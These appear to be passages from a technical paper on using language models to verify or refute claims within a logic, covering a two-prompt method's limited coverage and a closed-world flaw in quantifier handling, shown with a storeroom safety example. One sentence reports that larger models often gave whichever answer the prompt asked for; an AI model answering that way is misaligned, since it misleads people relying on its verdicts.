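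The scores for the two-prompt method cover only the 58% to 59% of claims on which it reached a verdict, so the improvement is smaller than it looks. Some of it may come from skipping hard claims. The larger models labeled about 30% of the claims both verified and refuted, which suggests that they often gave whichever answer the prompt asked for. Newer models may do this less. The method also took nearly three times as long as a single prompt.

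The proposed system would store each verdict permanently so that it could not change during a proof. If the laboratory later tested C, the old verdict of "neither" would remain until someone cleared the store.

Even this logic makes closed-world assumptions when a query contains "all". Its quantifiers cover only things that have a name in the system, so compound E is left out again. A less visible problem is that the logic tests a statement about "every compound in the storeroom" only on compounds verified to be there. Suppose the statement is "every compound in the storeroom is safe", and the language model verifies that B is in the storeroom and that B is safe. It refutes that C is safe, but can neither verify nor refute that C is in the storeroom. C is therefore left out of the test, and the statement comes out as verified and not refuted, even though a toxic compound may be in the room.

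For a safety check, the range should instead include every compound whose presence has not been ruled out. The range then includes C, so the statement is no longer verified. Guagliardo and Libkin's rewritten SQL queries treat possible matches the same way.
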